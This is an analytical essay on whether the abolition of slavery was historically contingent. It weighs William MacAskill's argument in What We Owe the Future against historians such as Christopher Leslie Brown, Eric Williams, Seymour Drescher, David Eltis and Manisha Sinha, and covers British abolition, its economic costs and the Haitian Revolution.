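# The contingency of abolition and MacAskill's case that moral progress is not inevitable

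## What "contingent" means, and how the British campaign began

Slavery was legal across most of the world in 1750, but today no country's law allows it. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that this change was not inevitable and that the modern world could have kept legal slavery. His historical account relies heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), a study of how the British campaign against the slave trade began.

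An event is contingent if a small, realistic change beforehand could easily have led to a different result. A claim of contingency needs to specify both the event and a period. If Parliament under a different government would have banned the slave trade in 1815 instead of 1807, the ban was contingent over a few years but not over a century. MacAskill needs a very long period, since he holds that slavery could still be legal now. "Contingent" is also a stronger term than "not inevitable". An outcome with a 95 per cent chance is not inevitable, but nobody would say that it could easily have failed to happen. MacAskill hedges when he uses the stronger term, and the essay *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him calling abolition "at least arguably" contingent to a significant degree.

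### A movement, two laws and a worldwide ban

Arguments about abolition often treat three events as one: a movement against slavery arose in Britain, Parliament legislated against the slave trade and slavery when it did, and slavery eventually became illegal everywhere. One of these could have been inevitable even if another was not. Slavery might still have ended later by another route if the movement was a fluke, and Parliament might have resisted for generations even if the movement was bound to arise. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), notes that MacAskill follows scholars in the field by separating abolitionism, the organised movement, from the legal ending of slavery, in which enslaved people in the Americas played a much larger part.

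Organised opposition began in North America. Philadelphia Quakers led the founding of the first antislavery society in 1775, and Vermont outlawed slavery in its constitution of 1777, as The New York Review of Books recounts. In London a small group founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade in 1787. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it enacted emancipation for most of the empire and voted £20 million to compensate the slaveholders, though most of the freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Brazil, the last country in the New World to end slavery, did so in 1888. Saudi Arabia kept slavery legal until 1962 and Mauritania until 1981.

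Brown puts most of the contingency at the start of this sequence. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an antislavery movement was unlikely to form at all. Once one existed, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely, because an antislavery lobby was active in Britain from 1787 to 1838 and could wait for a good opportunity.

The abolitionists' opportunities came from events that had almost nothing to do with slavery. William Pitt, the prime minister, died in 1806, and the ministry that followed happened to include Lord Grenville, Charles James Fox and others who had long favoured abolishing the trade. It lasted about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its members could achieve together. In 1832 the Reform Act, passed for largely unrelated reasons, widened the franchise and brought in a Parliament much more open to the abolitionists. The timing of the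 1807 and 1833 acts therefore looks highly contingent. It is harder to say the same of Britain passing such laws at some point within half a century, because the abolitionist lobby persisted.

Brown thinks the worldwide ban was not inevitable either, though he has put this more strongly on some occasions than on others. His reason is that other countries gave up slavery because of nineteenth-century Britain's example or pressure. If he is right, the worldwide ban depended heavily on whatever started the British movement.

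As Wyman-McCarthy reads them, Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, with its unusual circumstances after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made. They agree that the movement needed both. MacAskill calls such a period, when values can still take several forms before they become fixed, a moment of plasticity.

### From opinion to action

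Brown thinks people doubted the morality of slavery long before the abolition campaign, contrary to the familiar story that they discovered it was wrong and then acted on the discovery. Aristotle felt the need to argue that some people are slaves by nature, and Brown reasons that people would not have defended slavery if no one had doubted it. A long line of Roman and medieval lawyers held that slavery was contrary to natural law and existed only by human convention. Still, no one in earlier centuries organised an attempt to end slavery as such. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans before the Spanish court, but he was attacking one practice in one place.

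Enslaved people had always resisted by fleeing and revolting, and Brown counts their resistance as antislavery. On the Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* episode, he described his own, narrower question, in what he called the crudest terms, as why white people in Britain decided that black people in the colonies were worth worrying about.

The book therefore sets out to explain how dislike of slavery turned into action against it. It looks for the answer in changing British ideas of nation and empire, and rejects two older explanations, economic forces and middle-class humanitarianism. Brown's favorite comparison is with eating meat. He told 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of it and knows that the ethical grounds for doing so are indefensible. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he suggests that people a century from now may wonder whether we failed to notice the cruelty, when "we know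 it perfectly well". Eighteenth-century Britons were in much the same position with slavery, which was profitable and far away, and seemed to be how the world worked.

### The Quakers

The Society of Friends, or Quakers, was the first community to question slaveholding consistently, although members of this Protestant denomination had owned and traded slaves since they reached the Americas. Some Quakers were objecting to slavery by the 1680s, and dissenters such as Benjamin Lay continued to object in the following century. Quakers had no priesthood and no fixed theology, so the majority could not easily declare a dissenter's views unacceptable. The objections also drew on the Quakers' existing commitments to pacifism and simple living, since slavery required violence and created great wealth.

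Opposition to slaveholding went from a minority opinion among Quakers to a rule because they were worried about the denomination itself. By the middle of the eighteenth century, many Quakers feared that their religion had become a habit and that they were growing too much like their neighbours. Giving up slaves was a way to show what being a Quaker meant. In the 1760s and 1770s, Quaker meetings began expelling members who refused to do so. Quakers were not yet campaigning to change anyone outside the denomination.

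Geography also mattered. Brown points out that in the northern colonies slaves were typically 5 or 10 per cent of the population, never more than 20 per cent, and did the same work as poor white people. Quakers in Pennsylvania saw slavery firsthand without depending on it. Barbados also had many Quakers, but the whole society depended on sugar and slaves, and the few Quakers who objected were soon silent. This counts against any explanation based on Quaker beliefs alone, because the beliefs were much the same in both places. Brown does not think location was decisive either, since many societies have had some slaves without depending on them.

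The antislavery cause spread slowly beyond the Quakers. London's Quakers readily agreed that slaveholding was wrong, as hardly any of them held slaves. But when American Quakers asked them to lobby Parliament, the wealthy and well-connected among them refused to risk controversy. Anthony Benezet of Philadelphia did the most to carry the cause beyond the denomination, sending pamphlets all over the colonies and England. His writings became the model for most antislavery publications of the next two decades. His timing was also good, because the colonies had begun to quarrel with Britain about liberty.

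### The American quarrel

When the colonists opposed new taxes and regulations from London, they first claimed the rights of Englishmen. This argument failed, since Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. They then appealed to natural rights, which no parliament had granted. Benezet and other Quakers asked about the natural rights of the enslaved.

British writers raised the question too, with less friendly intent, saying that slaveholders had no business lecturing anyone on freedom. Patriots replied that there would be no slaves in America if British ships had not brought them. The contrast sharpened in 1772, when an English court ruled in the Somerset case that a slaveholder could not ship a slave out of the country. Many people concluded that English common law did not recognise slavery. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, and Brown finds their exchanges somewhat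 childish.

Yet the quarrel changed how people argued about slavery in public. As long as they saw it as simply the way of the world, they held nobody responsible for it. Blaming an opponent for slavery implied that people had chosen it and could choose differently. And if holding slaves is shameful, then opposing slavery is to a person's credit, a point Brown emphasizes.

He thinks only a split within the empire could have started the argument. Everyone with power had profited from slavery and had reason to keep quiet. If London had tried to regulate slaveholding while the empire was whole, the planters would have been outraged. The colonists had reacted furiously even to a Tea Act that lowered the duty on tea. For a couple of years after the defeat, the British elite asked what had gone wrong with its empire, and this gave an opening to people who already had doubts about the slave trade.

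Brown says that the Revolution created the conditions for the movement but did not cause it. He told 80,000 Hours that after the war nobody could go back to treating slavery as a fact of nature for which no one was to blame, but that this need not have led to a push against the British slave trade in the 1780s.

### What the campaigners wanted

Brown's method is to ask of each opponent of slavery what that person was trying to do. The answers vary a good deal.

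Before the Revolution, two men proposed alternatives to the existing system. Malachy Postlethwayt, an insider at the failing Royal African Company, wanted Britain to grow sugar, cotton and other crops in West Africa, which would have made the Atlantic slave trade unnecessary and, he hoped, rescued the company. Maurice Morgann, writing after Britain had gained new territories in the Seven Years' War, proposed to free slaves, arm them and settle them as colonists in hot regions that Europeans avoided. Both proposals appealed to British interests, but no movement followed, which fits Brown's view that arguments were never in short supply.

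Things went differently in the 1780s. James Ramsay, a doctor and clergyman, had lived in the British Caribbean for more than twenty years and owned slaves there. He wanted masters to treat their slaves less brutally and care for their souls. The planters' resistance radicalised him, and he came to see slavery as one symptom of an empire whose colonial elites cared only for profit. His publications shaped the later debate, and he was a link to the evangelicals, a group of devout, well-placed Anglicans that included the writer Hannah More and the politician William Wilberforce.

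The evangelicals wanted to convert the enslaved, and they correctly saw the slaveholders as an obstacle. They also wanted to make Britain more religious without putting people off, which was hard to do by preaching. A campaign for liberty and justice led by Christians offered a way. According to Brown, they were quite conscious of this and expected later generations to remember them for it.

Thomas Clarkson was still in his twenties when the London society formed. Brown regards him as the most important person in the English movement, because he was the first to think of a national public campaign against the slave trade and made it his sole work until 1807. Clarkson also wanted to make his name, which Brown does not hold against him, since a person needs a rather grand idea of himself to think he can lead such a campaign. Yet Brown says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain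 might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. This suggests that, once the war was over, the movement's form was more contingent than its existence.

### Moral capital and sincerity

Moral capital is Brown's term for the standing that people, groups and nations gain by taking a moral stand. In Britain after the American war, opposing the slave trade brought a lot of moral capital and required little sacrifice. Brown imagines a canvasser going round Nottingham with a petition, asking people whether they are for or against slavery. Signing put no one's livelihood at risk, because the slaves were overseas, and hundreds of thousands of people signed. In the United States, where people held slaves at home, the dispute over slavery led to civil war.

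Supporting abolition was not always so easy. Families who boycotted slave-grown sugar gave up something every day, and the £20 million of 1833 was public money. But by then opposition to slavery had become part of how the British saw themselves, and they were willing to pay to preserve that good opinion. The ease of joining explains the movement's rapid early growth better than its final success.

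Brown calls it one of his deepest convictions that self-interest and sincerity go together, so he does not regard the campaigners as hypocrites. He thinks that all of them, with the possible exception of Benezet, had some other purpose that mattered to them as much as ending slavery, or more, but that they were also really horrified by the slave trade. People who take up a cause already have a religion, a career and friends, and the cause has to fit with these to hold their attention for years. The wish to think well of themselves can finally make them act on a belief they have long held. On this view, the campaigners' other purposes help explain why sincere people who had long done nothing began to act.

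The campaigners' mixed motives affected what they asked for. Brown regrets not emphasizing more that they took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. Nearly all expected freed people to keep working much as before, and opposition to slavery coexisted easily with a belief in racial inferiority.

Brown has changed his mind on another point that bears directly on contingency. When he wrote *Moral Capital*, he doubted that new moral thinking in the eighteenth century had done much to bring the movement about, but he now gives it more weight. An old legal justification for slavery held that slaves were captives taken in a just war, whose masters had spared their lives. By the later eighteenth century, critics were treating this as a convenient fiction. Brown now thinks Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* was crucial here for non-Quaker antislavery writers. In the same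 decades, people began to value strong feeling, which earlier moralists had wanted to contain, and so to take their own horror at cruelty more seriously.

These changes were broader and slower than a colonial war, and they did not depend on who won it. The more they contributed to the movement, the less it depended on the accidents of the 1770s and 1780s. Brown does not claim that these changes would have been enough, and he points out that Europeans had talked about natural rights for centuries without starting a movement against slavery.

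## MacAskill's case against inevitability, premise by premise

Brown's history explains how one campaign began. To conclude that slavery might still be legal today, MacAskill also has to show that nothing else was bound to end it. He tries to do this largely by elimination in "Moral Change", the third chapter of *What We Owe the Future*. He considers four things that might have made abolition inevitable: the economic decline of slavery, mechanisation, a long trend of moral progress, and the spread of liberal ideas. He thinks the evidence is against the first three and is undecided about liberalism.

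### The Williams thesis

The best-known economic explanation comes from the historian Eric Williams. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that American independence began an irreversible decline in Britain's Caribbean colonies, just as Britain was turning towards free trade. The sugar planters had exhausted their soil and run up debts. They survived on a protected home market but produced more than it could absorb. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," Williams wrote, and in 1833 it demanded emancipation. He granted that the abolitionists were brilliant propagandists, but held that they won because the country's economic interests had shifted.

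Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), using the same kind of trade statistics as Williams to argue that Parliament abolished a trade that was expanding. He found that trade between Britain and the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The West Indian share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in the years around 1807, and its long decline began only well after Parliament had cut off the supply of new slaves. British ships carried about half of all the Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar.

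Reviewing the debate in The New York Review of Books in 1988, the historian David Brion Davis judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of the Williams thesis. But he noted that Drescher had not explained why so many people at the time believed the West Indies were in decline. Davis suspected they were thinking of old colonies such as Barbados rather than the rich new land in places like Guiana. If members of Parliament thought the colonies were failing, an economic motive could have influenced them even though they were wrong.

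MacAskill reports that five leading historians, including Drescher, broadly agreed with Brown that few scholars still hold the economic interpretation. He records some qualifications in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*. Michael Taylor would endorse only the milder statement that "ever fewer" historians of slavery held an explicitly economic view. Adam Hochschild wanted to stress that Williams deserved much credit for a different claim, that profits from slave labour helped to fund the start of the Industrial Revolution.

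*What We Owe the Past*, published in Logos, accuses MacAskill of turning Williams into a straw man. It accepts that there are many reasons to question Williams, but values his refusal to separate the history of slavery from that of capitalism. It says the word "capitalism" appears in MacAskill's book only in the title of Williams's book. It also objects that MacAskill cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his findings as consistent with a strong version of the Williams thesis.

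The dispute over Blackburn probably arises because Williams's name is attached to two claims, that slavery helped Britain to industrialise and that economic decline ended slavery. A historian can consistently accept the first and reject the second. Blackburn's *The Making of New World Slavery* deals with how slavery enriched Europe and ends in 1800, before Britain abolished the slave trade or slavery. MacAskill's note relies on Davis, who listed Blackburn among the scholars who reject Williams on the cause of abolition. *Slavery and British Industrialisation* also attributes several overlapping theses to Williams, and quotes the economic historian Barbara Solow's view that slavery "played an active role" in the pattern and timing of the Industrial Revolution.

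The claim about industry, if anything, strengthens MacAskill's argument, since it implies that slavery was more valuable to Britain. But Williams's emphasis on free-market ideology, which Wyman-McCarthy considers more enduring than the claim of decline, could weaken the argument, because the growth of capitalism could have been turning people against slavery even while it was profitable.

### What abolition cost Britain

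MacAskill's other evidence against the economic explanation is how much Britain paid to end slavery. If slavery had been dying anyway, Britain would have had little reason to spend so heavily. His figures are mostly sound, but some measure something different from what he suggests.

MacAskill puts the £20 million paid to slaveholders at 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual expenditure. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts it at about 5 per cent of GDP. The two figures are compatible, because the government then spent only about an eighth of national income. The sum was a sacrifice for taxpayers, but it also reflected the planters' power. The Duke of Wellington had let it be known that the House of Lords would block any bill the West Indian interest would not accept.

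MacAskill also says that emancipation raised the shelf price of sugar by about 50 per cent and cost the public £21 million over seven years. Both numbers come from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found a rise of 48 per cent between the last four years of slavery and the first four years of freedom. Fogel attributed the rise mainly to freed people leaving the plantations to grow food on vacant land, and partly to higher sugar duties, which helped pay for the compensation. When he adds the £21 million to the £20 million in compensation, he therefore counts some of the money twice.

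MacAskill says that traders took more Africans in the 1820s, after Britain had left the slave trade, than in any other decade except the 1780s, citing the SlaveVoyages database. Older counts are hard to reconcile with this. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), give 771,000 for the 1790s but an average of 525,000 a decade from 1811 to 1850. Later totals are higher. *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*, in The Conversation, gives 3.2 million people taken between 1808 and 1863. The exact rank of the 1820s matters little here, since on either count buyers in Brazil and Cuba still wanted slaves in huge numbers.

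MacAskill claims that enforcing abolition cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income every year from 1807 to 1867, several times what it now spends on foreign aid. He takes the figure from the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, who break it down as follows.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05 |
| Compensation to planters | 0.09 |
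| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The entries add up to 1.95, not 1.78, and the difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, which may already be part of the slave trade entry. Enforcement accounts for only 0.05 of the total. Adding the compensation brings direct spending to 0.14 per cent of national income, less than the 0.23 per cent that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Most of the 1.78 per cent is business that Britain gave up.

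Giving up business is a real cost, and it is the one that matters for MacAskill's argument because it suggests how much the slave system was still worth. But these entries are estimates of what Britain would have earned if it had kept trading in slaves. These estimates rest on the assumption that the system had a future, so they cannot be independent proof that Drescher was right about it.

Although the naval patrols cost little, they are better evidence of motive than the headline figure suggests. In research summarised by Marginal Revolution, the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that the patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak around 1850. They also studied the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons. MacAskill admits that Britain had some interest in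 denying its rivals cheap slave labour. But by the late 1830s, almost the only people in Britain who stood to gain were the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence, according to Kaufmann and Pape.

The evidence against economic decline is strong for 1807 and good for 1833, but it does not show what would have happened to slavery in 1900 or 1950.

### Whether machines would have ended it later

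MacAskill gives three reasons to doubt that industrial machinery would eventually have ended slavery by making it unprofitable, though he accepts that it could have reduced the share of people who were enslaved. First, much hard, low-skilled work is still not mechanised, such as fruit picking in the United States and much mining and farming in poorer countries. Even cotton harvesting in the American South was not widely mechanised until after the Second World War. Second, many slaves were domestic servants or were kept for sex, and steam engines could not replace them. Third, slaves have done skilled work that is hard to supervise. In ancient Greece they were carpenters, metalworkers, bankers, civil servants and managers.

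Nineteenth-century history supports him. In one of the books that Davis reviewed, the historian David Eltis argues that industrialisation made slavery more valuable. British mills needed cotton, and slaves grew almost all of it until the end of the American Civil War. British workers wanted sugar, coffee and tobacco. Cheaper manufactured goods also made slaves cheaper to buy on the African coast. Cuban planters used slave labour to run technologically modern sugar mills. Eltis remarks that if national income had been the only concern, the Royal Navy should have protected an illegal slave trade from Cuba to the American South.

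Brown told 80,000 Hours that nobody can prove or disprove what would have happened without the antislavery movements, but that he knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that simply decided they had had enough.

Still, MacAskill's examples work only against the simplest version of the objection, in which machines replace slaves job by job. Slavery had powerful defenders because plantation exports made people rich. If tractors and harvesters had eventually replaced field slaves, the remaining slaveholders would have been households with servants, and a government might have found them much easier to overrule. Mechanisation could then have made abolition likely without replacing every slave. But slavery could survive without plantations. Saudi Arabia still had an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 slaves around the time it abolished slavery in 1962.

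### Moral progress and its reversals

Some people think that humanity gradually comes to see moral truths, and that abolition was one result. MacAskill's first reply is that even if they are right, progress may be very slow, so abolition could have been certain to happen eventually and still not have happened by now.

His second reply is that the history of forced labour shows no steady improvement. In England and France, serfdom had replaced slavery by the end of the twelfth century, and free labour replaced serfdom after the Black Death. But the same countries went on to enslave Africans on a massive scale. In parts of Eastern Europe, landowners tightened serfdom after the Black Death.

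China is perhaps his best case, because governments there tried more than once to end or limit slavery. Wang Mang, a minister who had seized the throne, abolished it in AD 17 to weaken the great landowning families. It came back, as it did after several later reforms. Population registers from Liaodong in the 1620s counted more than two million slaves and perhaps six million commoners, so slaves made up between a quarter and a third of the population. China abolished slavery for good only in 1909. These reversals show that a legal ban can fail to last when it serves a ruler's passing interest and no movement supports it.

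MacAskill's modern examples are Nazi Germany, which used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union, where he says the gulag held six million people at its peak in 1946, or 8 per cent of the working population. These were industrial states in a century when almost everyone condemned slavery. But both systems were short-lived, and a believer in moral progress can point out that the gulag shrank drastically after Stalin's death. MacAskill can answer that Nazi forced labour ended because Germany lost a war it might have won.

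This refutes the idea of unbroken progress towards freedom since the Middle Ages. It is a much weaker objection to the view that the decisive change came in the eighteenth century, in the politics and economy of a few countries.

### The case that liberalism made abolition likely

Eltis holds a view of this kind, and it is the most serious rival to MacAskill's. He agrees that slavery was profitable and that ending it was against Britain's economic interest, so Drescher's evidence does not count against his view. He argues that people in north-western Europe came to think differently about coercion.

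For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, respectable British writers wanted to force the poor to work. They favoured low wages and harsh vagrancy laws, and some even proposed enslaving beggars. This made sense to people who thought that a country grew rich by exporting cheaply. By the later eighteenth century, the home market was growing, and workers with wages were also customers. Employers were discovering that people would work harder to buy things, often sugar, tobacco and cotton grown by slaves. Forced labour came to seem both wrong and counterproductive, first at home and then in the colonies.

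Once people believed that everyone had a right not to be coerced, consistency also pushed them towards opposing slavery. On this account, the campaigners were expressing a change that was already happening, and others could have taken their place.

Davis thought that a theory along these lines would rescue some of Williams's best insights, because it ties abolition to capitalism without requiring slavery to be unprofitable. The theory also fits the breadth of British support, which a handful of activists probably could not have created from nothing. Nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833, outnumbering opposing signatories by more than 250 to one. But Davis noted that local organisers in Manchester could also collect plenty of signatures for repressive laws. He described British abolition as the result of a "fortunate convergence" of economic, political and ideological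 circumstances, which is closer to MacAskill's view than to inevitability.

MacAskill says he would regard it as strong evidence for Eltis if antislavery movements had emerged independently among different groups of liberals, but he thinks they did not. French thinkers such as Montesquieu and Condorcet condemned slavery, but Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson, which shows that the French campaign was not independent. Montesquieu's ideas, however, predated the British campaign by decades. Whether France counts for or against Eltis depends on whether such ideas would eventually have produced a movement without the British campaign.

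MacAskill's main answer is that people can live with moral inconsistency for a very long time, which resembles Brown's point about meat. Many societies punish cruelty to dogs while raising billions of animals in factory farms, and they ban some drugs while selling alcohol. He does not insist that these are real contradictions, because people can always explain them away, and part of his point is that slaveholders had explanations too.

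Some of MacAskill's examples involve forced labour in liberal countries. The United States conscripted almost two million men during the Vietnam War. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery there but made an exception for punishment for crime. Mississippi used this exception to establish Parchman Farm in the early 1900s, a prison of nearly 20,000 acres where racially segregated convicts picked cotton under threat of whipping. The prison was very profitable, and its worst practices ended only in the 1970s, under legal pressure. American prisoners still work for about a dollar an hour or less.

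These cases show that liberal societies will accept forced labour for reasons they find respectable, such as national defence or punishment. But conscription is temporary, convicts' children are born free, and neither practice makes a person someone else's property for life. The United States before 1865 is a closer parallel, since it kept slavery for more than eighty years after declaring that all men are created equal. Its slaveholders gave up slavery only after losing a war. This is good evidence that liberalism and slavery can coexist for generations, though Americans also fought over the contradiction for much of that time.

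### Why emancipation might have stalled

Ruling out other causes does not by itself show that the campaign could easily have failed, so MacAskill adds some positive evidence. Part of it is Brown's account of the American Revolution, including the point that the planters' lobby would have been larger had the empire not split. MacAskill also quotes Brown's description of the antislavery movement as "a historical accident", but according to the notes to What We Owe The Future, Brown later took back the word "accident" because the movement had many causes and was not a random event.

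MacAskill relies for emancipation on Taylor, the historian who gave only qualified support to his summary of the economic debate. Taylor argues that abolishing the slave trade in 1807 did not settle whether slavery itself would end, and that defending slavery remained a respectable position in Britain until the early 1830s. Emancipation then passed because several things happened together. The Tories split over Catholic emancipation in 1829 and lost power, which made possible the Reform Act and the new Parliament. Antislavery societies kept up the pressure, and a slave revolt in Jamaica convinced many people that slavery could not last.

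Taylor thinks that without this combination emancipation could have taken many decades longer. He also suggests that it might have stalled altogether if it had not passed by 1838, because Wilberforce and another leading campaigner, Zachary Macaulay, had died by then. This second suggestion, which appears to rest on his correspondence with MacAskill, is weaker. Wilberforce was on his deathbed when Parliament was voting on the compensation, so the campaigners were already managing without him. The movement's religious base was also growing. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the three largest Protestant denominations outside the Church of England, which supplied much of its support, rose from about 3.5 per cent of English adults in 1807 to 6 per cent in the mid-1830s.

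Taylor's evidence therefore makes a convincing case that the timing of emancipation was contingent on a scale of decades. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, reportedly said in 1824 that he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years. On that schedule, slavery in the British Empire could have lasted until the 1890s, which would have been terrible but is still long before the present.

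### How much MacAskill concludes

MacAskill flatly rejects the view that economic forces made abolition nearly inevitable. But he sees merit both in the view that the liberal trend made it very likely and in the view that it depended on the particular campaign. On either view, he says, people's actions ended slavery, abolition was "not preordained", and the modern world could have had "widespread, legally permitted slavery".

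That does not quite follow if the liberal trend was what mattered. An outcome that thousands of people worked for may be less contingent than one that depended on a few, since others can replace anyone who drops out. In that case, slavery could have survived only if liberalism itself had failed or taken a very different form. MacAskill may well believe that this could have happened, but the chapter's evidence about slavery does not establish that.

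He is more precise in a note to What We Owe The Future, where he imagines rerunning history a hundred times. He thinks it more likely than not that, in somewhere between ten and ninety of those reruns, at least 1 per cent of the world's population would be enslaved when technology reached today's level. This is compatible with abolition having been quite likely. The 1 per cent threshold is also lower than it sounds, because he counts people as enslaved if others treat them in important ways as property, whether or not the law recognises it. He cites an estimate that about 0.5 per cent of the world's population is in forced labour or forced marriage today, so a world with twice as much illegal bondage as ours might meet his test even if no country had legal slavery.

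## Who ended slavery, and what a single history can show

In his account of who ended slavery, MacAskill gives the most prominence to Benjamin Lay, a Quaker with dwarfism who saw slavery first-hand in Barbados. Lay then harangued the Quakers of Philadelphia about it for twenty-seven years. At one meeting in 1738 he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice, spattering the people nearby. Several communities expelled him. *Celebrating Benjamin Lay died on this day 265 years ago* recounts that his wife Sarah, a respected Quaker minister, was also an abolitionist.

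MacAskill keeps a picture of Lay next to his monitor and calls him the paradigm example of a moral entrepreneur, a person who works out an unpopular moral view, lives by it and spreads it. Few historians have answered MacAskill directly, and the sharpest objections to this part of his book come from philosophers.

### The people MacAskill leaves out

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that revolution, war, politicians and the payments to slaveholders are nearly absent from MacAskill's account. He finds no mention of Abraham Lincoln, or of Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian Revolution, and he does not recall any mention of the American Civil War. Slave revolts matter in the book mainly because they encouraged or discouraged moral change in other people. Schliesser agrees that the world needs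 peaceful moral entrepreneurs but does not think they are enough.

Some of this is overstated. Wyman-McCarthy quotes a sentence in which MacAskill gives joint credit to "thinkers, writers, politicians, formerly enslaved activists, and enslaved rebels". MacAskill also cites the £20 million that Britain paid to slaveholders, but as evidence of how much the country would sacrifice. Schliesser is right that the payment also bought off opponents. Brown told 80,000 Hours that slaveholders saw emancipation as confiscation, and that some members of the elite who thought slavery horrible still worried about what it would mean for other kinds of property. Compensating slaveholders upheld the principle of property even though they lost the right to own people.

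Logos, in an essay of political philosophy rather than history, objects to MacAskill's portrait of Lay. MacAskill draws on Marcus Rediker's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay* (2017) but omits the historian's point that Lay rejected market values altogether and saw the end of slavery as one part of a new way of life. The omission does little harm to the argument about contingency. Rediker's point may even help MacAskill, because Eltis traces the abolition movement to the growth of markets and wage labour, and Lay's contempt for the market fits that explanation poorly. However, a single eccentric's views cannot refute a theory about broad public opinion.

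A bigger problem is that it is unclear how much abolition depended on Lay. He died in 1759, twenty-eight years before the London society formed, and the Quakers who later expelled slaveholders were also worried about the state of their own denomination. According to Schliesser, Lay also drew on earlier sources, admiring the writer Thomas Tryon and modelling his behaviour on the Cynics of ancient Greece. Schliesser adds that MacAskill ignores other influential philosophers, including James Beattie, Joseph Priestley and Adam Smith, who he thinks almost certainly influenced Wilberforce. The more sources antislavery thought had, the more likely it is that Britain would have had it even if Lay had never lived.

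Brown thinks individuals mattered, though he began his research determined not to write about heroes because he disliked how such stories flattered the nation and excused its empire. He told 80,000 Hours that he came to see individuals as important because movements start with particular people doing particular things. But he was talking mainly about Clarkson and the other campaigners of the 1780s, so his change of mind gives little support to the claim that Lay mattered.

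### Slave resistance

The historian Manisha Sinha gives a much larger role in abolition to enslaved people who resisted, whom MacAskill mentions only briefly. Her book *The Slave's Cause* (2016) came out six years before his, so it is not a reply to him. She told Brenner, in *Slavery and the History of Abolition*, that slave resistance "rather than bourgeois liberalism" was central to the American movement. Earlier historians had written about Black abolitionists, but mostly as a separate subject, which left the general history of abolition unchanged.

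Sinha read nearly every slave narrative published before the Civil War, and every issue of The Liberator, the newspaper that the white abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison ran from 1831 to 1865. She found that Black abolitionists shaped the movement's programme and tactics throughout. Garrison famously condemned the US Constitution as a "covenant with death", a phrase Sinha discovered he took from a forgotten pamphlet by James Pennington, a Black clergyman.

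Her account of fugitives bears most directly on contingency. Everyone who escaped to the North made people there choose between sheltering a fugitive and sending one back. After Congress passed a harsher fugitive slave law in 1850, federal marshals could order bystanders to help with a capture, and northerners who had ignored slavery became angry about it. Enslaved people thus helped bring on a national crisis by acting in their own interest, and nobody had to persuade them that slavery was wrong. A review of *The Slave's Cause* goes so far as to say the slaves emancipated themselves, a view W. E. B. Du Bois and Herbert Aptheker had put forward long before.

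Sinha says that in the United States the connection between resistance and abolition was "intimate and proximate". Schmon's *Abolition*, an essay in political theory, similarly claims that the idea of abolition emerged in Britain and France as a declaration of solidarity with slave uprisings in the Caribbean. This claim does not fit the British evidence well. Jamaica had a major revolt in 1760, but a British movement formed only a generation later, and its members took little interest in what enslaved people wanted.

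MacAskill anticipated this complaint, writing that a full account of abolition would need a whole book to cover the countless acts of resistance and campaigners such as Frederick Douglass, Harriet Tubman and, in Brazil, Luís Gama. He concentrates on what is hard to explain, quoting Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious", whereas it is surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. Enslaved people have resisted throughout history, so resistance alone cannot explain why a campaign succeeded in nineteenth-century Britain and not in any earlier slave society.

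This reply works well for explaining why abolition happened when it did, but poorly for judging whether slavery would have lasted, because an unsurprising cause can still make an outcome likely. If resistance was always present, and conditions after 1750 gave it a better chance of success, slavery might have ended in many places without moral entrepreneurs. Leaving out the unsurprising causes makes abolition look more contingent than it was.

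### Haiti and the French law of 1794

Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue, is the obvious test. It was the richest slave colony in the Americas when its slaves rose in August 1791. By 1793 the French commissioners there were also fighting Spain, Britain and rebellious white colonists, and they proclaimed emancipation to win the slaves to their side. In February 1794 the revolutionary assembly in Paris extended emancipation to all the French colonies. Napoleon reversed this policy in 1802, and his troops restored slavery in Guadeloupe. But in Saint-Domingue the former slaves fought back, yellow fever killed much of the French army, and Haiti declared independence in 1804.

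British antislavery played no part in these events in Haiti. Britain had not yet banned its own slave trade, and British troops spent five years trying to conquer Saint-Domingue and keep its plantations running on slave labour. The Royal Navy helped the rebels in 1803 by blockading the French, but only because Britain was at war with Napoleon.

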